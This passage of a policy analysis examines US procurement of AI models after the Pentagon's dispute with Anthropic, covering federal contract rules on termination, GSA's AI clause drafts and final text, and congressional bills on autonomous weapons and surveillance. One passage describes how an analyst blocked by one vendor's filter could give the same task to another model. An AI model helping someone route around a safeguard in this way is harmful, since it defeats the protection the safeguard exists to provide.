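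Hegseth's other vendors were also poor substitutes at the time. Officials admitted to Axios that replacing Claude would be very difficult, and it was unclear whether Grok could do all of Claude's work. The replacement took the Pentagon about seven months. On February 24, the Pentagon could therefore argue more persuasively that it would have alternatives than that it already had them. Amodei still refused, although if he believed that his competitors would soon sign, he had reason to expect that the military would use another company's model for the purposes he opposed.

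The prediction largely came true. OpenAI signed on February 27, when the Pentagon urgently needed a second supplier, and says it kept full discretion over its filters. Google signed two months later, when the Pentagon already had agreements with two other developers, and reportedly gave up that discretion. This is consistent with each new supplier weakening the position of the next. But two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Google may have cared less than OpenAI about the filters or feared a designation more.

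The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said of the Google deal that avoiding dependence on a single vendor was a priority, according to Tom's Hardware. Michael gave a commercial reason in September, when he told Vincent that the best model changes every month, "maybe every week". That is a sound reason to buy from several companies even if none of them restricts how its models are used.

The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said current language models are too large and slow to run on board a drone, so the terms on weapons may not matter much yet. He was more worried that once companies had accepted "all lawful purposes" for today's models, they would find it harder to ask for limits on more capable ones.

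Having several suppliers on one network can also weaken each one's safeguards, because they prevent a use only if every available model or filter blocks it. If a filter around ChatGPT blocks an analyst's request, the analyst may be able to give the same task to Grok. OpenAI's filter could still matter if its model is clearly better at the task or if someone reviews the blocked requests. Otherwise, the work goes ahead without OpenAI's model.

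## Federal contract rules on vendor terms and ending service

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each negotiated with the Pentagon over what the military could do with their models. But any company that sells to an American agency also accepts standard rules that it can rarely negotiate, and these largely determine who can end a contract and what happens during a dispute. In 2026 the government's purchasing agency, the General Services Administration (GSA), added a clause for AI. An early draft of it would have given civilian agencies much the same freedom that the Pentagon had demanded from Anthropic.

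### Who can end a contract

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs most federal purchases. Under its standard terms, the government can end a contract for its own convenience, even if the vendor has done nothing wrong. The government pays for the work done and the reasonable costs of stopping, but not for the profit the vendor expected on the remaining work. Since *G.L. Christian and Associates v. United States* (1963), courts have read this right into contracts that left it out. A vendor can contest a termination by arguing that the government acted in bad faith, but rarely succeeds. An agency that only wants to stop using a model can therefore do so easily.

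Vendors have no matching right. If a vendor believes an agency has broken the contract, the FAR's disputes clause has long required the vendor to "proceed diligently with performance" while the dispute is pending. Under the Contract Disputes Act, the vendor first submits a claim to the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for the agency. If the officer rejects the claim, the vendor has 90 days to appeal to a board of contract appeals, or a year to sue in the Court of Federal Claims. The case can take years. If the vendor stops work in the meantime, the government may terminate the contract for cause and charge the vendor the extra cost of a replacement.

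A claim can also ask for an interpretation of a contract term. A developer whose contract banned mass surveillance could seek a ruling on whether a particular search violated the ban, but the agency could keep searching until the ruling came. Courts have sometimes excused a vendor from performing after a serious breach by the government, but a vendor that stops work on that basis risks a judge later disagreeing.

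GSA's regulation, the GSAR, applies the same principle to software licenses. Agencies have traditionally bought commercial software under the license the vendor offers everyone, and the GSAR automatically adds government terms to that license. One of these terms bars the vendor from withdrawing or suspending the government's rights on its own initiative unless the contract permits it. A vendor that thinks the agency is in breach must pursue its claim "while continuing performance". This rule used to be in paragraph (w) of GSAR 552.212-4. GSA has since rewritten the regulation, and *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) puts the rule in paragraph (v), effective October 19, 2026. GSAR 552.232-78 repeats it almost word for word.

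If Unit 8200 had been an American agency buying through GSA, Microsoft would apparently have had to keep providing the storage while it pursued a claim, unless the contract itself allowed a suspension. A suspension right in Microsoft's standard terms would probably not have been enough, because the government's language applies "notwithstanding any other provision" of the vendor's agreement.

Paragraph (v) also prevents a vendor from making material changes to its terms after the contract is signed, including any that change the government's rights or lower the level of service. If a developer discovered a dangerous new use of its model, it would need the agency's agreement to add that use to its list of forbidden uses, whereas it might be able to add it without a business customer's agreement. The developer usually could not get a court to order the agency to stop either, because the paragraph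 rules out injunctions against the government unless a statute explicitly provides for them.

### Other transaction agreements and platform partners

The Pentagon's 2025 awards to AI developers were other transaction agreements, to which the FAR and the Contract Disputes Act generally do not apply. Unless the parties negotiate terms on termination and disputes, the vendor has no automatic duty to keep working during a dispute, and a court may not give the Pentagon a right to terminate for convenience.

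With this freedom, a developer that the Pentagon badly needs might obtain a right to suspend service over a forbidden use, but the Pentagon could also insist on a stricter ban on suspension than the FAR's. OpenAI says it has the right to terminate over a breach. An ordinary federal contract would give it less than that, so the company had good reason to negotiate a termination clause.

Other transaction agreements of this kind are for prototypes. If a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can award a follow-on production contract without a new competition. When it uses an ordinary contract, the standard rules on termination and disputes apply again, and a developer may lose flexibility just as the military begins to use its model widely.

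A developer that sells through a platform partner often has no contract with the agency for that work. The Contract Disputes Act lets contractors, but not their suppliers, bring claims, so Anthropic would have needed Palantir's cooperation to bring a claim over the Pentagon's use of Claude in Palantir's software. Palantir would still owe the Pentagon the service it had promised, whatever Anthropic did.

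Prime contractors usually protect themselves by writing into their subcontracts the same duties they owe the government, including the duty to keep working during disputes. It is not public whether Palantir did this with Anthropic. If it did not, Anthropic may have been legally freer to stop supplying Palantir than it would have been to stop supplying the Pentagon directly.

For purchases through GSA, GSAR 552.232-78 largely closes this gap because it covers license terms supplied by "any person or entity other than the Government". If a reseller offers a model with the developer's license attached, the ban on suspending service becomes part of the developer's license too.

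### The March 2026 draft of GSA's AI clause

On March 6, 2026, two days after Anthropic received Hegseth's letters, GSA released a draft clause for AI purchases, GSAR 552.239-7001. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) places the release in the context of the government's "very public breakup" with the company. But Holland & Knight (2026) report that GSA had already circulated a first draft in January, and the text released in March is dated February. It is unclear when the language on lawful use was added, so the dispute may have influenced the draft without being its origin.

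The license in GSA's draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered "any lawful Government purpose" and was "irrevocable" for the duration of the contract. The vendor could not have withdrawn it even if it believed the agency was misusing the model. Under the draft, a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The clause overrode any conflicting vendor terms. A contractor that resold another company's model was responsible for that company's compliance.

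The ban on refusals did not require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights. A filter that blocked lawful requests because of the vendor's usage policy would apparently have violated the clause, but a refusal trained into the model could have stayed. Agencies would have struggled to apply this distinction, since users see much the same refusal either way. The distinction would also have favored developers that build their limits into the weights over those that rely on a safety stack, even though a stack is much easier to adjust when it blocks legitimate work.

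The draft's last paragraph let an agency and a vendor revise the license and several other provisions for a particular order if both agreed. An agency could have accepted a ban on mass surveillance, for example. But the vendor would have had to ask for the ban in each order, and an official with no strong view would probably have kept the default terms.

The draft would also have made it harder for a vendor to discover a forbidden use. It required "eyes off" handling, which meant the vendor's staff could read government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. The vendor had to record each instance in a log the government could see. Vendors also could not use government data to inform their "business decisions", which might have included a decision to enforce a usage policy.

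### Industry's objections and the June draft

The March draft quickly drew objections to its scope, its ban on foreign components, its unlimited license and the informal way GSA was making the rule (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). GSA then published a revised draft in the Federal Register on June 17 and invited comments until August 3 (GSA, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026).

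The June draft dropped the phrase "any lawful Government purpose" and the ban on refusals based on vendor policy. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) quotes the new license, which was still irrevocable but was limited to the contract's purposes and scope and to the features the vendor sells commercially. An agency that bought a model to draft letters could no longer cite the license to justify using it for surveillance. But if the agency used the model for surveillance anyway, the vendor still could not revoke the license.

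GSA also softened the termination rules. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), an agency would now have to give the vendor written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating for cause. The draft also capped how much a vendor might owe for removing its system. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a trade group, asked GSA to say how long a vendor would have to fix a problem.

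In July, Robles (2026) reported in *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* that contractors thought the draft was better but still wanted changes. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026) welcomed the narrower license but objected to duties that developers of open-weight models could not realistically meet. A company that publishes its weights may not know that a contractor has built its model into a product for the government.

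The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) described a similar problem for contractors, most of whom do not run the models inside the products they sell. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, participants at a July listening session also complained that the clause overrode standard license terms and might conflict with a federal law that favors buying on commercial terms.

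Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had "major issues" with the draft, including its possible exclusion of open-source AI, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Palantir, which supplies the military's Maven software, asked GSA to withdraw the civilian clause altogether.

GSA took about three months to drop language very similar to the term over which the Pentagon had broken with Anthropic. GSA's clause would have applied to many ordinary software companies, which could object together and in public. The Pentagon, by contrast, was negotiating privately with a few developers, most of which were willing to accept its terms.

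### The final clause

GSA issued the final text in late September as a class deviation, a change to its rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers could use the text immediately, had to use it from October 19, and may add it to existing contracts. The deviation will remain in force until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment.

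| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| License to the government | Irrevocable, for "any lawful Government purpose" | Irrevocable, for the contract's purposes and scope | No return to the March wording reported |
| Refusals based on vendor policy | Banned, but no duty to retrain | Ban removed | No ban reported |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the vendor fixes performance issues | Same | "At any time" |
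| Vendor's share of removal costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, if it broke the rules on political bias | Capped | At most 25 percent of the affected order |
| "Government usage context" | Mentioned but undefined | Undefined | Defined |

The final clause overrides any conflicting contractor policy, terms of service or click-through agreement, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Vendor terms that do not conflict should remain in force. The GSAR's order of precedence still includes the vendor's license, below the description of what the government is buying and the mandatory terms on disputes.

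The clause also limits what a vendor may learn from the government's use of its product. The drafts did not define "government usage context", and Lawfare argued in August that this phrase would determine what vendors could do with what they learned. The final definition covers information that exists because the government used the model and that reveals how the government works or supports an inference about its nonpublic activities. It applies even if no single record is revealing. For example, a month of late-night requests in an unusual language from one embassy could show what its staff was working on.

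The definition resembles a test that Tillipman, the procurement law specialist, proposed in July. She told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, that it helps clarify the line between protecting sensitive information and damaging the product. However, that sensitive information may also be a vendor's best evidence that its usage policy was breached.

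Companies that provide hosting, security, maintenance or technical support may access government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. This rule probably allows an automatic filter that runs as part of the service. Having the vendor's employees read flagged prompts to check whether an agency is following the usage policy is harder to justify, because the service can run without it. A vendor that wants its employees to do this should get it written into the contract.

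A contractor must also tell the government within seven days about any material change to a model that weakens safety guardrails, increases bias, or makes the output worse or less truthful. A stricter filter might require notice too if it made the model less useful. The clause does not appear to require the government's approval for every change.

The final clause strengthened the government's position on ending service. The June draft let an agency suspend use until the vendor fixed a performance problem, while the final version lets an agency suspend use at any time. Contractors gained a firm limit on removal costs. If the government terminates a $4 million order for cause, the vendor owes at most $1 million toward removing the system. Contractors must also report their own material violations of the clause within 72 hours.

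GSA also removed most references to "unbiased AI principles", which come from a 2025 executive order against "woke AI". Vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to train models to prioritize accuracy and objectivity. Tillipman welcomed the change; she considers the original requirement unworkable, both technically and as a contract term. But the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that an agency could call content ideological to justify rejecting a vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the final version a better balance but said an official might still "attempt to force the hand of a vendor".

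### Whether a vendor can still enforce a usage policy

The clause in the March draft would have overridden almost any restriction on lawful use, unless the agency had agreed otherwise, because the restriction would have conflicted with the license. The final clause, as Will and Wiley describe it, has no comparable rule. A restriction that is part of the contract therefore probably still binds the agency, but it is harder to enforce because the GSAR's separate rule on continued performance still applies.

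Suppose a federal benefits agency buys a hosted model through GSA, and the contract includes the developer's ban on using it to make high-stakes decisions without human review. A newspaper then reports that the agency is using the model to reject disability claims, with an employee approving hundreds of rejections at a time. The developer probably cannot verify the report on its own, because it does not need to read the claims to provide the service.

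The developer can complain to the contracting officer, who might answer that the employee's approval counts as human review. The developer can then file a claim asking for an interpretation of the ban, but it has to keep the service running in the meantime. If it closes the agency's accounts, as it might with a business customer, it breaches the contract unless the contract specifically allows this. Even if the developer wins its claim, it may receive little compensation, because it may be hard to show that the agency's breach cost it money. The people whose claims the agency rejected suffered most of the harm, but they are not parties to the contract.

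A filter might prevent the use without suspending the whole service. If the filter already blocked such requests when the agency signed the contract, the developer could argue that the agency never acquired a right to make them. A filter added after the dispute began would look more like a suspension of rights, and the agency could treat it as a breach. A developer would do better to describe its filters in the contract than to rely on a general right to enforce its policies.

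The developer could also stop taking new business. GSA's schedule contracts have traditionally let either side cancel on 30 days' notice, but agencies can generally hold the vendor to orders they have already placed. This makes leaving the contract slow, though still easier than suspending service over a disagreement.

The continued-performance rule can also cause a problem when an operator discovers that a model is giving dangerously wrong answers. The developer may want to take the model offline immediately, while the agency may prefer a flawed tool to none. The rule applies whether the vendor objects to the customer's conduct or worries about its own product. But an agency would often welcome the warning, and can suspend use itself at any time.

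### Which contracts the clause covers

The final clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an AI agent or another product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It does not apply when a contractor uses a model only for its own internal work, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. GSA planned to add the clause in a November 6 update to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of prenegotiated contracts that agencies can order from.

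The clause covers subcontractors only if they handle government data. Nvidia had asked for roughly this in its comments, writing that duties should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". A developer that publishes its weights and never sees the government's prompts should therefore avoid most of the obligations, while one that hosts its model for a prime contractor would not. The clause exempts prime contractors from passing on its foreign-control requirements for fully open models, whose makers also publish their code and training data, but not for open-weight models.

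The clause does not govern the Pentagon's main classified AI agreements. GSA's rules apply to its own contracting staff and purchases, while defense contracting officers use the FAR and the Pentagon's supplement to it. But a defense office can order products through GSA's government-wide contracts. If an Army office bought a document editor with a built-in chatbot this way, the clause would probably apply to that order.

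Anthropic continued to sell to civilian agencies under GSA's rules. On October 27, eight days after the clause took effect, GSA expanded its agreement with the company (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Agencies get a 40 percent discount on Claude usage with no minimum purchase. The agreement's restrictions on use are not public. The new clause evidently did not deter Anthropic from selling through GSA, but the discount is weak evidence of what either side conceded on usage policies.

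### The Pentagon's October 2026 guidance

On October 20, the Pentagon's contracting policy chief, John Tenaglia, issued guidance on AI purchases. According to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), the guidance implements the executive order whose principles GSA had just removed from most of its clause. The order requires language models to be truthful and politically neutral, and forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless a user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

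Compliance with the order is mandatory, but military offices can tailor the Pentagon's templates to the risks of each purchase. Tenaglia supplied the templates, which cover deciding what information a purchase requires, asking vendors for it and making it part of the contract. According to the guidance, a contractor further from the original developer will usually know less about a model. Palantir, for example, can describe how its software uses a model but may have little information to provide about how OpenAI trained it.

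These principles concern a model's answers, so they do not directly prohibit a usage policy. A contractual ban on autonomous weapons, for example, does not make the model partisan. Training a model to refuse requests is a less clear case, because an official might regard the refusals as an ideological judgment built into the model. Michael had already complained that Anthropic's principles could give Claude a "policy bias". The guidance lets contracting staff ask vendors about such training before they buy.

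Harper's report mentions no "any lawful use" clause among the templates. Hegseth's January memorandum set a deadline for adding such language to AI contracts, which passed in early July, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a standard clause. The term has instead appeared in individual agreements, with wording that varies by developer.

Officials may use an unpublished template, and the instruction binds them even without a standard clause. But a developer with enough bargaining power can still seek additional wording, as OpenAI did in March. A published clause would make such exceptions easier to notice and probably harder to get. The Pentagon would also normally have to seek public comment on the clause, at least when it tried to make it permanent, and companies could then object together, as they did to GSA's draft.

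## Whether limits on military AI should come from vendors, the Pentagon or Congress

Limits on military use of AI have mostly come from individual negotiations. In Anthropic's Washington lawsuit, outside groups argued over whether a vendor should set any limits for a military customer. While the judges were considering the case, Congress's armed services committees began drafting their own limits.

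### The private veto

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration, has made the most direct case against vendor limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that officials who answer to the public should define the terms of war, rather than "profit-seeking corporations". He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to a company making itself part of military systems and then keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

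That concession narrows the dispute a good deal. If Anthropic may refuse all military sales of Claude, it is unclear why it could not offer Claude for all but two uses. The Pentagon was free to reject those terms, and it used Claude under them for more than a year.

Thayer's better argument is that a buyer can easily refuse a condition before it has built anything on the product, but not once it depends on the product. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed for four technology trade groups, supports him on this point, although it takes Anthropic's side. It notes that contractors often cannot tell which lines of their own code came from Claude, and that the model is not "a plug-in application that a company can uninstall and easily replace".

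But a customer can also become dependent on a supplier that imposes no restrictions, which can then raise its prices or go bankrupt. Congress addressed dependence on vendors more broadly in the defense act for fiscal 2026. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions in the Annual US* describes a section that requires the intelligence agencies to draft model contract terms that reduce their reliance on proprietary technology and make it easier to connect different vendors' systems. The agencies do not have to use these terms, but if they did, a vendor's conditions would matter less because switching vendors would be cheaper.

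The accountability argument is also weaker when the use is secret. Voters can punish an official for a bad decision only if they learn of it, and they are unlikely to learn how an analyst used a model on a classified network. Leaving the decision to officials is therefore not the same as leaving it to the public. This does not mean that a company should decide instead, since Anthropic could not see the use either.

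Commanders separately object that they need to know in advance what their tools will do. The institute's brief groups withholding a product, altering it and attaching conditions to it as one risk, but these are different problems. A written ban on two clearly defined uses is fairly predictable, but a right to suspend service during an operation is not. A contract could keep the ban, drop the right to suspend and leave any dispute for a judge to settle afterward. The tool would then keep working, but a forbidden use could continue until the judge ruled.

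### What the maker knows

Developers defend their limits partly by arguing that they know their models best. They see how a model fails across millions of users, in ways a military evaluator might never think to test. Amodei relied on this knowledge when he explained his proposed guardrails to the Pentagon in January.

However, a developer that knows of a fault in its model has a clearer case for warning the military than for banning the use. An aircraft manufacturer tells the air force how much stress a wing can take, and a pilot under fire may decide to exceed that limit. Similarly, a commander might accept a model that makes mistakes if the alternative is a tired officer who makes more, and the developer does not know what the alternatives are.

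This reply assumes that the military can check the developer's warnings for itself. The Pentagon has an independent office for testing weapons, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). With fewer testers, the Pentagon would have to rely more on what developers tell it and would find it harder to justify overruling a developer that considers its model unready.

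### What the law already allows

The main objection to mass surveillance is that much of it may be legal, and this has little to do with reliability. *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) introduced a brief by two civil-liberties groups, the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The groups call the Pentagon's promise to stick to lawful uses "cold comfort", because American privacy law is decades behind the technology.

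Their examples come mostly from the Pentagon itself:

- The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged buying location data from American smartphones. It keeps the records in a separate database, which analysts can search with only internal approval.
- U.S. Special Operations Command bought access to a tool that lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the phones inside it and follow one of them elsewhere.
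- Military customers bought location data that a broker had collected through ordinary apps, including Muslim prayer and dating apps.
- Five Pentagon components, among them the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, bought records that can reveal which websites people visit.

The groups say AI can process datasets in moments, work that once took dozens of analysts weeks or months. Most of their evidence on purchases dates from 2020 to 2024 and shows what agencies have considered lawful, but not that the Pentagon has used a language model this way.

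If the law has a gap, though, a company's usage policy is a poor way to fill it, because it covers only that company's model and gives the people under surveillance no rights. The groups' own brief defends Anthropic's right to argue for guardrails and does not claim that contracts can replace privacy law. Supporters of vendor limits can reasonably answer that Congress has known about the purchases for years without banning them, and that a partial limit is better than none in the meantime.

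### Whether suppliers would leave

The trade groups also predict that the government will lose suppliers if it treats vendors harshly. Since 1994 Congress has told agencies to buy commercial products where they can, largely on commercial terms. An agency may add clauses that a law or executive order requires, or that fit normal commercial practice. TechNet and the other groups argue that if a dispute over such terms can end in a designation, technology companies will "rationally recalculate" whether government work is worth the risk.

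Events since the groups filed their brief in April 2026 have so far given this prediction little support. Eight companies had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks by May, and Anthropic expanded its sales to civilian agencies in October. Business groups make the same prediction about many other rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) that limits on share buybacks could force companies out of defense work entirely.

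But the eight agreements are weak evidence that suppliers are content, because the companies signed soon after the Pentagon had punished one that refused. Companies that do little defense work are probably the most likely to leave, and they would do so by not bidding, without any announcement.

### Missiles, repair manuals and language models

Officials who find vendor limits strange are often thinking of ordinary weapons. A missile maker does not tell the military whom it may attack, but the company may withhold repair data, so that the military has to call the company to fix equipment the military owns.

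Congress is trying to weaken even that kind of restriction. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, reports that both chambers' bills would by default give the government the right to use technical data for its own purposes. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which opposes the change, a contractor that wanted to keep tighter control of its data would need clear and convincing evidence that it was entitled to do so.

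In the arms trade, governments set the limits on use. A country that buys American weapons normally promises to use them only for purposes such as self-defense and not to pass them on without permission. This precedent supports the Pentagon's position because, under it, the use of weapons is a matter between governments.

The comparison with missiles breaks down because a language model has far more uses. The military chooses a missile's function before buying it, so the design already excludes nearly every use to which its maker might object. The same language model can summarize a maintenance log, rank targets or profile a crowd, and its developer can exclude a use only through a contract term, a filter or training. Commercial software is a closer comparison. Its licenses often restrict use, though they seldom restrict a government's military operations.

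A missile design may also stay in service for decades, while developers release new models every few months. A ban based on unreliability may be out of date after the next release, or a new version may have a fault the old one lacked. Such a ban could sensibly depend on test results for each version and lapse once a version passes. This approach would have suited Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons, but not its objection to mass surveillance.

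### The Pentagon's own rules

The Pentagon could also set its own limits on AI, as it already does for autonomous weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before deployment. Unlike vendors, the officials who write and apply these rules have security clearances, understand the missions and can give orders to the units involved.

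But the directive is much more permissive than Anthropic's ban. Its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not require a person to control each shot. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person could assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review process in cases of urgent military need.

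The Pentagon wants the weapons, and it also writes the directive that governs them and grants the exceptions. In his January memorandum, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". On June 5, 2026, Trump ordered him to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year.

The Pentagon could have used its own rules to ease the dispute with Anthropic. It said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans. A public directive forbidding the practice would have put that in writing while leaving the decision with officials. Anthropic might still have objected that a later secretary could rewrite the directive. Critics found the same weakness in the policies that OpenAI's contract cites.

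### The defense bill for fiscal 2027

A statute would be harder to rewrite. On autonomous weapons, though, Congress has recently used its annual defense authorization acts mainly to find out what the Pentagon is doing. The fiscal 2024 act required a briefing whenever the directive changed, the fiscal 2025 act required annual reports, and the fiscal 2026 act required notice of each waiver within 30 days, but none of these provisions forbids a weapon.

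The draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10, 2026 goes further than the House bill, which mostly directs the Pentagon to improve its own policy. The Senate language largely follows a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted. The House entries below come from a subcommittee's May draft, as printed in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, and later amendments may have changed them.

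| Subject | Senate committee's bill | House subcommittee's text |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Human judgment, a way to intervene, and records of how the system selected targets | The Pentagon must update its policy within a year |
| Nuclear weapons | No AI in the decision to launch or detonate | No ban |
| Surveillance | No use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States | No ban |
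| Faults | A repository of failures and near misses | A reporting program with protection for contractors |
| New models | General support for wider use of generative AI | A goal of deployment within 30 days of public release |

The Senate's weapons provision is weaker than some coverage suggested. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the bill essentially bans lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". That phrase comes from the existing Pentagon directive, so a weapon that selects its own targets could still be legal. Liang describes the committee as largely endorsing the Pentagon's adoption of lethal autonomous weapons. The bill would still make law of a policy that the Pentagon can now change, and it would spell out what human supervision involves.

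By contrast, the House provision sets loose requirements but applies them broadly. It covers systems that recommend or "materially influence" decisions about force, including those that help develop targets. It would therefore cover software such as Maven, where a model proposes targets and a person approves them, a use that neither of Anthropic's red lines covered.

The surveillance ban could matter more to the dispute with Anthropic. Read literally, it would stop an Army office from using any model to trace protesters through purchased phone records. But Liang finds the committee's text less specific on domestic surveillance than rival bills by other Democratic senators. The Coons bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) also refers to "long-standing frameworks" that protect Americans' privacy. If the final law only cited those frameworks, it would have the same weakness as OpenAI's first contract, because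 the civil-liberties groups complain that the existing frameworks allow too much.

Definitions can also be too broad. The *HALO Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill by Adam Schiff, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human involvement. Because of the word "or", a weapon system that only identifies targets, and leaves a soldier to select and engage them, might count as autonomous.

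### What the bills offer vendors

Neither Liang nor Basumallik and colleagues mention a provision that addresses whether the Pentagon may demand "any lawful use" or that narrows its power to designate a supplier. The House text does make supply chain risk assessments part of the security testing for models on the department's shared AI platforms. Routine testing of every vendor would be fairer than a memorandum one official wrote during a negotiation, but it would not stop the secretary from using section 4713 against a company that refused a term. Congress could settle the question that divided the appeals court by stating whether "manipulate" covers restrictions a vendor disclosed.

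Vendors might gain more from the House's reporting program. Contractors and subcontractors at any level could report a dangerous fault in good faith, and the Pentagon could not take adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone". The word "alone" greatly weakens this protection, because an official angry about a report could also cite a rejected contract term, much as Michael's memorandum combined complaints about terms with complaints about the press.

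The program is also better suited to reporting faults than misuse. It covers systems operating outside "approved safety, legal, or mission guardrails". If Pentagon lawyers had approved a search of Americans' data, a developer that considered the search wrong would probably have nothing to report.

The bill's fate was unsettled in early December 2026. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reported that the House committee approved its version in early June. The full House later passed a version. In the Senate, a July 14 vote to begin debate failed with 50 votes in favor and 46 against, short of the 60 needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). By mid-October, the Senate's version had cleared only its committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate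 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) reported in December that Congress was still weighing additions to the bill.

### Contracts and statutes on a closed network

A contract can change faster than a law. OpenAI and the Pentagon rewrote their surveillance terms within days, while Congress spent at least six months on its bill. The fiscal 2026 act ordered the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing AI models, but the method is not due until June 2027 and the first assessments of major systems not until January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that a system counts as "major" only if it has at least 500 users a year, which could leave out a powerful system that only a few planners use. They suggest that any detailed rules on autonomous weapons expire after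 one or two years, so that Congress has to revisit them.

A contract can also set terms for a particular product, such as requiring that a filter stay in place, requiring a warning about a known fault or ruling out one version for one task. Congress is badly placed to write rules this detailed, and they would soon be out of date.

A vendor's contract binds the Pentagon only while it uses that vendor's model. A statute could forbid a kind of search outright, whichever model an office used, and would remain in force after the Pentagon replaced a difficult supplier, as it did with Anthropic.

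Secrecy weakens statutes as well as contracts, because people have great difficulty challenging surveillance they cannot prove. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. A lawsuit to enforce a ban on AI surveillance could fail for the same reason, even if an agency was breaking the ban.

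Congress can order the Pentagon to keep records and show them to people with clearances, such as inspectors general and the staff of the armed services committees. A vendor can secure this by contract only if the Pentagon agrees. The Senate bill would require records of how autonomous weapons select targets. Neither Liang nor Bloomberg Law describes a similar requirement for surveillance, where the people affected are least likely to find out what happened.

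Congress is the better source of limits on surveillance because the objection to it applies to every vendor's model, and the people affected need protection whichever one the Pentagon buys. Limits based on a model's faults are better left to contracts and military testing, because they should change with the model. A contract could provide some of the oversight that Congress can if it required the Pentagon to log uses near a forbidden category and let an inspector general check the logs. The inspector could tell the vendor whether the Pentagon had kept to the terms without revealing the operation.
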